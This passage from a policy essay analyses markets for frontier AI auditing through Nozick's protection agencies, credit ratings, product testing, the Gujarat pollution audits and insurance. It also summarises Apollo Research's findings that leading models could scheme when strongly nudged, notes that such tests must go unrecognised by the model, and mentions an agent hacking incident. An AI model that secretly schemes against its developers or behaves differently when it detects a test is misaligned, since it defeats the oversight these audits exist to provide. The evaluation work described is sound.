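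The licence also conflicts with Nozick's view that even the dominant agency may not demand approval in advance. Suppose a new auditor, R, has excellent tests but no licence. Nozick's agency could stop R temporarily while it examined the tests, but would then have to let R continue. Under the FRONTIER Act, R's assessment wouldn't fulfil a developer's duty even if every expert agreed that it was better than the licensed IVOs' assessments.

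The bill is closer to Nozick in its treatment of models. Developers have to register, publish information and accept assessments, but they don't need the government's approval before they release a model. The Secretary can restrict a model only after deciding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. IVOs, by contrast, would have to show that they are qualified before they could operate.

One defence of this difference is that R can still publish its findings, audit compliance and sell its work to hospitals and insurers. It just can't issue the report that the law requires. But a developer that would rather hire R must still hire another auditor or pay a penalty. Nozick would ask what gives the state the right to require this.

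Nozick's own argument suggests an answer, since it lets people resist procedures they can't assess. The public can't tell whether R's tests would notice a model that helps to make a weapon. If officials wait until after the audit to check the tests, they might discover that the tests were worthless only after the weapon had killed someone. R can supply the missing information by applying for a licence. On this view, the state may insist on seeing R's methods, but it has no good reason to reject R once it knows they work. A fixed limit such as Connecticut's is harder to justify, since it can exclude an auditor whose reliability nobody doubts.

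### What a developer would be owed

A developer that has always tested its own models could appeal to Nozick's principle of compensation if the law no longer let it rely on those tests. Suppose its tests cost $1 million a year and the law replaces them with an outside audit for $4 million. The people the audit makes safer could owe the developer at most the extra $3 million, just as the driver with epilepsy is owed no more than the extra cost of taxis.

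The developer gets even that much only if paying would leave it disadvantaged. As with the independents who can afford part of a protection policy, we can subtract what it could comfortably pay:

compensation = $4 million − $1 million − what the developer can comfortably afford

The result can't fall below zero. A start-up that could spare $500,000 would be owed $2.5 million. A developer that met the bill's definition of "very large" would have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so the extra cost of $3 million would be at most 0.03% of its spending, and it would be owed nothing. Even for a developer that had spent only $1 billion, the extra cost would be 0.3% of its spending.

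If the developer has to keep running its own tests, the audit saves it nothing, and the maximum rises from $3 million to $4 million. This case is more realistic, because the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives requires large developers to assess their own models as well as pay for audits. Even $4 million wouldn't disadvantage a company of that size.

A developer might object that its own tests are as good as any auditor's, so nobody has a right to require an audit. Nozick would have to take this seriously, because he lets people forbid only procedures that are much riskier than their own or that they can't assess. But a developer's tests are hard to assess if it keeps its evidence secret. Locke's worry also applies, since a company that judges its own model may give itself the benefit of the doubt.

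### What the excluded auditor loses

R has lost business, which is different from having to pay for an audit. R is probably owed nothing for the loss because, like Nozick's manufacturer, it has other ways to make a living. It can still sell compliance audits or work as a subcontractor. R would have a better claim if it depended entirely on adequacy assessments, but even then its staff would know how to test AI, so it could probably find other clients.

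R's strongest claim is for delay. If the Under Secretary took nine months to examine R's plan and then approved it unchanged, R would lose the $600,000 in profit it would have earned in that time. Nozick's agency owes full compensation for holding up a procedure that turns out to be reliable, so by analogy R would be owed that amount. The FRONTIER Act does not provide for such a payment. If it did, officials would have a reason to decide quickly, but they might also be tempted to reject an applicant to avoid admitting that the delay was unnecessary.

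### Exemptions, subsidies and protection from lawsuits

Laws can reduce the burden of audits in several ways, but only some of them work as compensation. An exemption saves a small developer the cost of an audit but doesn't protect the public from the risk. It makes sense if small developers can't build dangerous models. The bill relies on this assumption in exempting from the compliance audit developers that have spent less than $1 billion. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If training became much cheaper, a developer could build a dangerous model for less than $1 billion, and only Congress could subject that developer to the audit.

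A subsidy is closer to what Nozick had in mind, because the public pays for its own safety and the developer still gets the audit. A government could provide the audit itself, just as Nozick's agency supplies protection rather than money. Its AI institute might test a small developer's model for free, or at a price that left the developer no worse off than before. The subsidy would have to be limited to developers who couldn't comfortably pay, because otherwise it would mostly go to companies that Nozick thinks are owed nothing.

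Protection from lawsuits, which California's SB 813 offered, is a poor substitute. Suppose two developers each pay $3 million more for an audit. The careful one expects $200,000 a year in successful claims, and the careless one expects $20 million. If passing the audit protected both from all such claims, the careful developer would recover only $200,000 of its $3 million, while the careless one would gain $17 million. People harmed by the careless developer's models would bear the loss, even though the audit was meant to protect them. A strict audit might fail the careless developer, but the arrangement would then depend on the audit being strict.

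SB 813 and Ball's framework are easier to defend as bargains than as compensation. Certification would have been voluntary, so a developer without a certificate would not have been forbidden to do anything and would not have been owed compensation. The bargain may still have been unfair to the people who would have lost their right to sue, since the developer and the state would have made it without them.

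The FRONTIER Act puts the excluded auditor, R, at a disadvantage by giving immunity only to licensed IVOs. A legislator following Nozick would do more for R, perhaps by offering a provisional licence or help with the cost of a first assessment.

### Electrical products before and after 1988

American product testing shows what can happen when a government stops favouring particular auditors. The system behind Brundage's vacuum cleaner example began with insurers who wanted to know which electrical goods were likely to start fires. With their support, William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer who had inspected wiring at the Chicago World's Fair, founded what became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894. UL wrote safety standards and tested products against them, and inspectors, retailers and buyers came to recognise its mark.

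UL's rise has something in common with Nozick's account of money. An inspector could accept the mark because others accepted it, which gave manufacturers more reason to want it. The government hadn't ordered anyone to found UL or trust it. But Factory Mutual, which also grew out of the insurance industry, tested products too.

The government strengthened the position of UL and Factory Mutual in the 1970s. The new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required employers to use approved equipment in many cases, and some of its rules named those two as the laboratories whose approval counted. A competitor could run the same test, but its approval was of no use to a manufacturer whose customers had to follow those rules. MET, a smaller laboratory, challenged the arrangement in court.

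In 1988, OSHA replaced the named laboratories with a general procedure. Any laboratory could apply to become a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" if it had the necessary skills and equipment, proper controls and complete independence from the manufacturers and users of the products it tested. UL and Factory Mutual received five years of temporary recognition without going through the new procedure. In 1989, MET became the first newcomer to gain recognition, and there are now about twenty recognised laboratories.

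The change increased the number of firms far more than the number of standards. OSHA recognises each laboratory for particular tests, many of which follow standards that UL wrote. A manufacturer can therefore have a lamp tested against a UL standard by one of UL's competitors. OSHA alone still decides which laboratories to recognise, but it doesn't have to sell tests or choose one laboratory over another. Like the system after 1988, the FRONTIER Act names no auditor. However, its applicants would have to bring their own tests, whereas a new electrical laboratory could start with a standard that was already well known.

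Manufacturers that test their own products fared worse than the new laboratories. The European Commission asked OSHA to accept a manufacturer's own declaration that a product met the standard, as the EU does for many electrical goods. OSHA refused in 2010 because it hadn't seen enough evidence that such declarations would protect workers as well as independent tests do. American manufacturers still have to pay an outside laboratory to test the equipment these rules cover, and OSHA doesn't compensate them. They can usually pass the cost on to the employers who buy the equipment, so it is hard to argue that they are disadvantaged in Nozick's sense.

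## Developers who choose their own auditor

American manufacturers can't approve their own electrical equipment, but they choose and pay the recognised laboratory that tests it. AI developers mostly choose their auditors too, and under the FRONTIER Act the largest would choose and pay their licensed auditors, the IVOs. Ann wants a strong protection agency, but a developer may prefer a lenient auditor because the auditor will be judging the developer itself.

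This changes the tipping condition. In the earlier example, six developers chose between criteria A and B, and each of them valued B's better tests. But if better tests mainly make a model more likely to fail, a developer may see them as a disadvantage, which makes q negative. Suppose that b = 1 and q = −2. The last developer then chooses B only if at least four of the other five use it, so it chooses A even if they favour B three to two. The weaker criteria could therefore become the dominant standard even if early choices didn't happen to favour them. If they didn't become dominant, they could still stop B from dominating, because a developer that expected to fail under B could choose an auditor that used A.

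### What a hidden failure is worth

Suppose that a model is flawed, and that each auditor would independently pass it with probability 0.3. A developer that hires one auditor gets a pass 30% of the time. If it hires three and shows only the best result, it gets a pass unless all three fail the model. The probability is

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657.

If a developer could choose among five auditors, each of which independently fails a given model seven times out of ten, the chance that at least one would pass it is 0.832, even though none of them has lied or lowered its standards.

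The calculation overstates the danger if the auditors tend to make the same mistakes. If all three used the same tests with the same access, they would usually reach the same verdict, and the developer would gain little by asking another auditor. Differences between auditors help them discover each other's mistakes, but also give developers more chances to find a favourable verdict.

A hospital that sees that a model passed an audit has to work out how likely the model is to be safe. Suppose half of all models are safe, and each auditor passes a safe model with probability 0.9 and a flawed one with probability 0.3.

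| What the hospital sees | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| A pass from the only audit | 75% |
| A pass from one of three audits, with the other results hidden | 60% |
| All three results: three passes | 96% |
| All three results: two passes and a failure | 56% |
| All three results: one pass and two failures | 6% |

When developers can hide audit results, every pass is less convincing, even for developers that had nothing to hide. The hospital can learn more from three audits than from one if developers must disclose every engagement and its result, since one pass and two failures would then be strong evidence against the model.

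The duty to disclose has to begin when the developer hires the auditor, because otherwise a developer could end the audit just before the verdict. With disclosure, developers would probably order fewer audits. A developer that secretly tried up to three auditors, stopping at the first pass, would buy an average of 2.19 audits for the flawed model (1 + 0.7 + 0.49). Disclosure might reduce that to one, so the market may support fewer auditors.

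A developer can shop for an auditor without first failing an audit. Auditor P passes a model if no more than 1% of known attacks succeed, so a developer can try those attacks itself and go straight to P without approaching the stricter Q. A developer can also bargain with a single auditor. Burnat and Davidson note that audits may depend on negotiated data, measurements and publication rights. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. No public case seems to show a frontier developer hiding a failed audit, though outsiders would be unlikely to know about one if the contract was confidential.

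### Why two ratings can be worse than one

Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest. They grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade while investors read it for free. Agencies charged investors until the early 1970s. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) notes that the switch coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which made it hard to stop investors from sharing ratings. Public audit reports have a similar problem, because few hospitals will pay for a report they can download for free.

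*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; journal version 2012) compares a market with one credit rating agency to a market with two. In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and each agency receives an imperfect signal about which it is. The issuer, which is selling the investment, sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to buy and publish it. Some investors understand the conflict of interest this creates, while others trust any rating they see.

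Suppose each agency's signal is right 80% of the time. With one honest agency, a bad investment gets a good rating in 20% of cases. With two, its issuer gets at least one good rating in 36% of cases (1 − 0.8²) and needn't publish the other. Careful investors will wonder why there is only one rating, but trusting investors will buy too much.

The agencies may also be dishonest. In the model, an agency inflates a rating if its fee exceeds the expected damage to its reputation. Suppose bad investments default 25% of the time, and the agency would lose $10 million in future profits if investors caught it lying. After a bad signal, the chance of a default is 20% (0.8 × 0.25), so an inflated rating costs the agency $2 million on average. The agency would inflate the rating for a fee of $3 million but not for $1 million.

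A second rating agency can make lying more or less attractive to the first, since it reduces both the fee a lie would earn and the future profits it would put at risk. But it always gives issuers another agency to try for a favorable rating. Bolton and colleagues found that, over a broad range of assumptions, investors and issuers together were better off with one agency than with two, even though two ratings could contain more information.

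Bolton and colleagues also used the model to examine an agreement between New York's attorney general and the three main rating agencies, under which issuers pay in advance, whatever the rating turns out to be. This removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still hide the ones they dislike. The researchers therefore recommend compulsory disclosure as well. They also recommend oversight of the agencies' methods, because an agency with a guaranteed fee may not work hard for it.

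### Ratings after Fitch's growth

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated American credit ratings until Fitch, a much smaller agency, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how Moody's and S&P behaved under weak and strong competition between 1995 and 2006.

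Where Fitch's market share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), about one company in five was rated one step better. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time and accounted for their finances, the effect shrank to about one company in nine and was less statistically certain.

The ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one calculation, companies with poor ("speculative") ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with good ("investment-grade") ratings when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

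Shopping doesn't easily explain these results, because S&P and Moody's rate nearly all corporate bonds sold to the American public, whether or not the company pays. Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, and so gave it less reason to protect that reputation. They point out that structured products, which bundle many loans together, are different because their issuers can prevent a rating by withholding information. Deep AI audits are closer to ratings of these products than to ratings of corporate bonds, since they too depend on information that the developer can withhold.

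Other researchers have questioned the effect of competition. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after the smaller agency DBRS did. Becker and Milbourn themselves mention research in which a second agency improved the ratings of insurance companies. An extra competitor may therefore do no harm and sometimes helps, but the evidence gives little reason to rely on competition alone for strict audits.

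### Lenient results in a concentrated market

Credit ratings have been lenient even with few major competitors. In 2007, just before the financial crisis, the three largest agencies had 98.8% of all outstanding ratings from agencies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025). Many structured products that had received the top rating collapsed in value over the next two years. Bolton and colleagues quote an email from an analyst at one of the main agencies, who wrote that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

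The same three firms still had 94% of the ratings at the end of 2023, when there were ten registered agencies. Most ratings are of government securities, and without them the three firms' share was about 79%.

| Type of rating, end of 2023 | S&P, Moody's and Fitch together | Largest smaller agency |
|---|---|---|
| Government securities | 98.9% | KBRA, 0.6% |
| Financial institutions | 88.7% | DBRS, 5.9% |
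| Other companies | 86.4% | Egan-Jones, 6.7% |
| Asset-backed securities | 67.2% | DBRS, 22.9% |
| Insurance companies | 58.6% | AM Best, 33.4% |

Part of the explanation is that the parties who rely on ratings choose which agencies to accept. According to an opinion piece in Open Banker, mutual funds, pension plans and insurers often accept only bonds rated by S&P or Moody's, and sometimes Fitch, even if another registered agency has rated them. If hospitals and insurers similarly required METR audits in their contracts, METR could become dominant whether or not its audits stayed strict.

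### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting plants must hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different system. Plants that stayed under the existing system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit. Proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so auditors were presumably inventing some of their results.

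The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

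Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that only 41% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to look compliant without seeming too good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new rules reduced that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most.

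Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm reported higher pollution at plants assigned to it than at plants that had chosen it, so the false readings depended partly on how plants hired and paid auditors, not just on the auditors' dishonesty.

Many auditors competed under Gujarat's old system (42 firms took part in the first year), and their dominant practice was to report a reading just under the limit. Leniency could become the standard without any one firm dominating the market. The system also had safeguards on paper. An auditor could check the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of anyone who filed false reports.

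Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes together, so they couldn't measure each one's separate effect. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and checks would do less if auditors could still win clients with a reputation for leniency.

AI audits would be harder to check than the Gujarat readings, which engineers typically repeated within about ten days using the same equipment and procedures. Somebody could repeat P's 2,000 attacks on a model just as easily, but METR's judgement of whether Anthropic's research had crossed a threshold would be harder to repeat.

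### Reputation and licences

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, expects competition to discipline IVOs because each would build a track record. It argues that no developer wants to work with an auditor known to be slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. That is probably true, but a lenient auditor can be quick and cheap. Reputation can make auditors strict only if they need the trust of hospitals, insurers and governments as well as developers.

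METR's experience suggests that this can happen. METR criticised several of Anthropic's risk assessments, and Anthropic responded by giving it more access. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its claims has good reason to keep a critic, but less reason if it expects the critic to report something that would stop a profitable release. Reputation also works slowly when failures are rare. Becker and Milbourn note that agencies often rate bonds ten or twenty years before repayment is due, and a catastrophe might take as long to prove an AI auditor wrong.

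A regulator can supplement reputation by revoking licences. The SEC withdrew permission to rate government bonds from Egan-Jones, a small agency, 13 years ago. In *SEC Casts Doubt On Egan-Jones' Reentry Into Bond Ratings*, Corso (2026) reports that the SEC still doubts whether the firm is ready to return. Egan-Jones kept its other business and had more than 14,000 ratings outstanding at the end of 2023. Removing S&P from the government bond market would be much harder, because it has issued 55% of the outstanding ratings there. The threat of revocation is therefore most credible against auditors that the market doesn't depend on.

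Licences don't end conflicts of interest, either. In its 2024 inspections, the SEC found that a senior employee at one credit rating agency had taken part in both selling and setting ratings, which SEC rules prohibit. The agency denied that the employee had tried to influence a rating.

The SEC also forbids agencies to rate a client that provides 10% or more of their revenue. It refused Egan-Jones a temporary exemption in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026). An AI auditor that worked only for the six developers in the White House accord, and earned the same from each, would break a similar rule because each client would provide about 17% of its revenue. It would need at least eleven clients paying equal amounts to comply. Large accounting firms could comply easily, while a specialist would have to find other income.

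In their 2023 paper *Both Eyes Open*, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han looked for incentives that would keep private regulators careful. They used an evolutionary model of Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, in which companies and regulators tend to copy whoever is doing well. They found that a bounty for catching unsafe companies can fail because companies learn to behave well under a careful regulator and badly under a careless one, so the careful regulator catches nobody and earns nothing. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected.

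Suppose, for illustration, that good tests cost a regulator an extra $1 million and that the reward is $5 million. With a bounty, a careful regulator loses $1 million because its clients behave and it collects nothing, while a careless one that finds nothing breaks even. With the recommended payment, the careful regulator earns $4 million. The careless one earns $5 million if the government doesn't notice what it missed, and nothing if it does. Good tests are therefore more profitable only if the government notices more than 20% of the time. The scheme works only if the government can check the regulators and its reward exceeds anything a developer might pay for leniency.

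### Assignment, payment and rotation

Random assignment removes the advantage of being lenient. Suppose auditor P passes 60% of doubtful models and auditor Q passes 20%. If developers can choose, P may get all the clients. If an official assigns the models at random, both firms stay in business and 40% of the models pass. But two equally doubtful models can get opposite verdicts by luck, so developers would probably demand common criteria. Someone must also keep the list of auditors and make the draw, so random assignment could preserve many firms while giving a single gatekeeper more power.

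If developers pay into a central fund, the number of auditors depends on the fee the fund sets. A high fee won't necessarily attract more firms, because honest audits cost more to carry out. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an auditor who started taking all the measurements would spend an extra 26,000 rupees, while the average payment rose by only 21,000 rupees.

Compulsory rotation requires at least two firms. P could audit three developers and Q the other three, and they could swap every three years. Each firm would have some reason to be careful, since its successor might find what it had missed. But if developers choose the successor, every change gives them another chance to shop for an auditor. Three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation for the auditors of American public companies, but Congress left it out of its 2002 reform.

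| Remedy | Number of audit firms | Criteria | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of every engagement | Possibly fewer, as developers order fewer audits | Still varied | Whoever enforces disclosure |
| Random assignment | Several, if the list is open | Pressure to become common | Whoever keeps the list |
| Central payment | Depends on the fee | Little direct effect | Whoever runs the fund |
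| Rotation | At least two | Little direct effect | None, if developers choose the successor |
| Compulsory insurance | Depends on whom insurers trust | Several, unless insurers share them | Each insurer |

### Would insurers impose one standard?

Under the compulsory liability insurance proposed in AI Frontiers, an insurer that relied on a lenient auditor would pay the resulting claims. The Institute for Law & AI, which republished the proposal, explains why insurers often reduce risks as well as price them. An insurer with safer clients can offer cheaper policies, and once it has sold a policy, it keeps the money it saves on claims. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how people drive.

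*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes an old precedent, the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. Trout and Dattani work for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, so they have an interest in the comparison. Burnat and Davidson provide some independent support with a model in which liability for actual harm makes a company more careful even if outsiders can't see much of what it does.

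Insurers can't yet judge AI developers well. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers often can't see which models a client uses or whether its controls exist. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and insurers still lacked good ways to verify their clients' security. Google has arranged AI cover with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, but Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* describes such tailored deals as exceptions. If insurance became compulsory, insurers might therefore start by asking for audits without knowing which ones to trust.

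Insurers would have good reasons to ask for the same tests. Each insurer can learn more from claims if all its clients have taken the same tests, and insurers could learn faster by pooling their records. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, might also write the same audit requirement into many contracts. But an insurer with better tests than its competitors can offer careful developers a lower premium, so it has a reason to keep those tests to itself. Even nineteenth-century American fire insurers supported both Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual. A shared set of basic tests seems more likely than a single complete standard.

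A developer could also shop for an insurer. Competition between insurers would help with leaks and other common harms if careless insurers soon lost money on them, but it wouldn't help with catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage, which is an expected loss of $500 million a year. An insurer with $10 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $10 million a year. It could profitably sell the policy for $15 million a year and ask the developer few questions about safety.

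Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover AI disasters directly, in a programme that large developers would have to join and pay into according to their risk. Without private insurers in between, the government could use its prices to influence developers' behaviour. The programme would also come much closer to imposing one standard, because a developer would have little use for an audit that didn't lower its fee. Trout acknowledges that in an existential catastrophe the government, like a private insurer, couldn't pay, so it would have no financial reason to price that risk correctly.

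## Specialisation, secrecy and national borders

A government that provided insurance for AI disasters and charged developers according to their risk would have to know how dangerous each model was. It could hardly learn that from one small team, because people who can break into a company's network can rarely also tell whether a virology experiment would work, and few of them know how to trace a risky decision through a developer's records. Developers also keep secrets from auditors, and governments don't fully trust evaluators from other countries.

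### Four kinds of expertise

OpenAI arranged for outside teams to test GPT-5 on long unsupervised tasks, scheming and deception, planning laboratory experiments, and offensive hacking. It let the teams use their own methods, which have little in common.

Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions. According to its *Scheming research*, Apollo assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with other recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions. In December 2024, Apollo found that several of six leading models could scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal. Such results are hard to interpret, because a model that deceives after a strong nudge may only be following instructions. The auditor needs people who can design tests in which deception would help the model reach its goal, but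 which the model does not recognise as tests.

Testing AI models' knowledge of biology requires laboratory scientists. In 2025, researchers at SecureBio and their collaborators published 322 questions about practical problems in virology, such as why an experiment had failed. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own fields, and OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered about 44%. An expert on software agents couldn't have written those questions or spotted o3's wrong answers.

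The staff who build UK AISI's simulated company networks need to know how real networks fail, but they can score the result fairly objectively, since the model either takes over the network or doesn't. An auditor of internal controls works mostly with people and records. For example, the auditor might pick twenty alerts from a developer's monitors and find out who read each one, how quickly, and what they did about it.

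One firm could try to buy all four kinds of expertise. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes work that will include attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Faculty, a British AI company that Accenture agreed to buy in January, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. For each company, that minimum averages $200 million a year, nearly twelve times what METR received through the Audacious Project in 2024.

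Money may not be enough, because developers want the same people. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be worth more without the sale. If that is right, the price OpenAI considered for one specialist company was at least five times the minimum Accenture has said it will invest.

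Subcontracting is cheaper. Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation programme with endorsements for particular specialities, so that their proposed consortia could include a firm qualified only in biology. But the firm that signed the final report would still have to judge the specialists' work, and a firm that can't do virology will struggle to tell a good virology report from a bad one.

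Specialisation therefore does little to prevent one auditing brand from dominating, but it does more to prevent a single team from doing all the work. It may also create several small monopolies, each in one type of test. Suppose developers spend $20 million a year on biological tests, auditors keep 25% of that after direct costs, and each auditor needs $5 million for laboratory scientists and secure equipment. The market can then support only one such auditor (0.25 × 20 / 5 = 1), however many firms compete to test for deception.

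### What developers let auditors see

Expertise is of limited use to an auditor who can't see the model. Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

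The METR team at Anthropic uses company equipment and has access much like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto the team's reports. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access. The pilot that followed appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI agrees a scope with each assessor. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

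| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Much like an employee's | Agreed scope for four months | Agreed scope for six weeks |
| Redactions | Narrow, with no veto | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Another limit on reports | | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to use what employees say | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
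| May explain how restrictions affected its conclusions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The right in the last row matters more than it may seem. In its November assessment, METR published a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers could see how much of the argument they were missing, though not what Anthropic had removed. Apollo Research calls such rights "meta-transparency" and considers them an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI.

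Transluce published its terms in unusual detail. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which supplies the computing power and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report each request and OpenAI's answer. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, including findings about at least one internal model that the public won't see.

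That last restriction is serious if a problem arises early in development. Apollo Research says this happened in a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. Transluce may now be able to find such a problem, but it couldn't warn anyone outside by publishing its results on an internal model.

### Whether secrecy favours one auditor

A developer that must share its secrets with auditors has good reason to use few of them. If each auditor independently has a 1% chance a year of a serious leak, the developer's risk is 1% with one auditor and 3.9% with four (1 − 0.99⁴). METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May, others tried to reach internal data through a part of METR's system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they got nothing sensitive, but it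 treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

An auditor that already has good security can use it to win more clients. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know that an unreleased model exists and who owns it, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). This lets rivals use the same auditor without showing one another their work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought.

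METR's staff also learn where a developer keeps its records and which of its tests to doubt. A new auditor has to learn this too, and the developer has to vet the auditor's staff and negotiate a contract. This favours the auditor the developer hired first, whether or not it has the best tests.

Developers nevertheless have a reason to keep more than one auditor. If METR were the only auditor anyone trusted, it could threaten to leave whenever a developer demanded too many redactions. OpenAI has avoided depending on one assessor by giving different jobs to four. Each sees part of the company, and OpenAI can decline to renew any agreement without losing the other three.

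Nozick's dominant agency holds power that its clients can't easily take back, whereas developers can withdraw the access that gives an AI auditor its lead. Secrecy can therefore help one auditor get ahead of its rivals, but that auditor is unlikely to gain authority over developers as long as they control access. A law that guaranteed auditors access would change this and make it easier for newcomers to compete.

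### National evaluators

Nozick's second outcome, in which a border separates two agencies, fits national AI evaluators better than private auditors, because a government's authority ends at its border. A developer can drop a private auditor it dislikes, but it can escape the EU's rules only by keeping its model out of the EU.

Governments have practical reasons to employ their own evaluators. Properly testing whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon may require classified knowledge, which a government won't give to a foreign institute and may not give to a private firm. The results are also dangerous, because an evaluator that finds out how to turn a model into a powerful hacking tool has, in effect, acquired the tool. The United States would therefore be very unlikely to let a Chinese state laboratory examine an unreleased American model, and China would be just as reluctant to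 let an American one examine its models.

Evaluators also have different jobs in the four main jurisdictions. CAISI and UK AISI test frontier models mainly for dangers to national security. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. In China, companies that offer chatbots to the public generally have to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. The standard for that assessment covers 31 kinds of risk, including content that violates "core socialist values".

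Some of these criteria conflict. When CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, it measured, among other things, how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. An answer that counts against a model in an American test may be the one it needs to give to pass a Chinese test. Agreeing on testing methods would not remove that conflict, because the two governments disagree about what a good answer is.

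CAISI could test DeepSeek's models because anyone can download them. Evaluators can therefore test models from other countries, though their verdicts don't bind anyone there. The comparison with Nozick is weakest here, because models also cross borders. Ann can escape a distant agency by staying at home, but a model that France has banned can still harm people in France if criminals run it elsewhere. This gives governments some reason to look for a common authority.

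Borders divide private firms far less sharply. METR works with American, British and European government bodies at once. In accounting, the four largest firms have affiliates in China that audit companies listed in New York. For more than a decade, China kept American inspectors from examining those affiliates' papers, on grounds of national security. It relented in 2022, after Congress had threatened to remove the audited companies from American stock exchanges. The same accounting firms worked in both countries throughout the dispute.

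Borders are probably the strongest obstacle to a single worldwide gatekeeper, but they do little to prevent one gatekeeper in each country, or one private firm serving most countries friendly to the United States.

### Two labels for the same forests

Forest certification shows that rival standards can last even where no border separates them. A certificate shows buyers of wood or paper that an auditor has checked how the owner manages the forest. Two schemes have competed to offer certification since 1999, often in the same countries.

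Environmental groups, timber traders and indigenous organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, after governments had failed to agree on a binding forest treaty. Its members vote in three equally weighted chambers, environmental, social and economic, so forest owners can't outvote everyone else. Many European owners of small family woods thought FSC's rules suited large estates and gave owners too little say. Their associations founded what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) in 1999. It endorses national schemes that meet common requirements, including one that American timber and paper companies had started. PEFC now covers considerably more forest than FSC.

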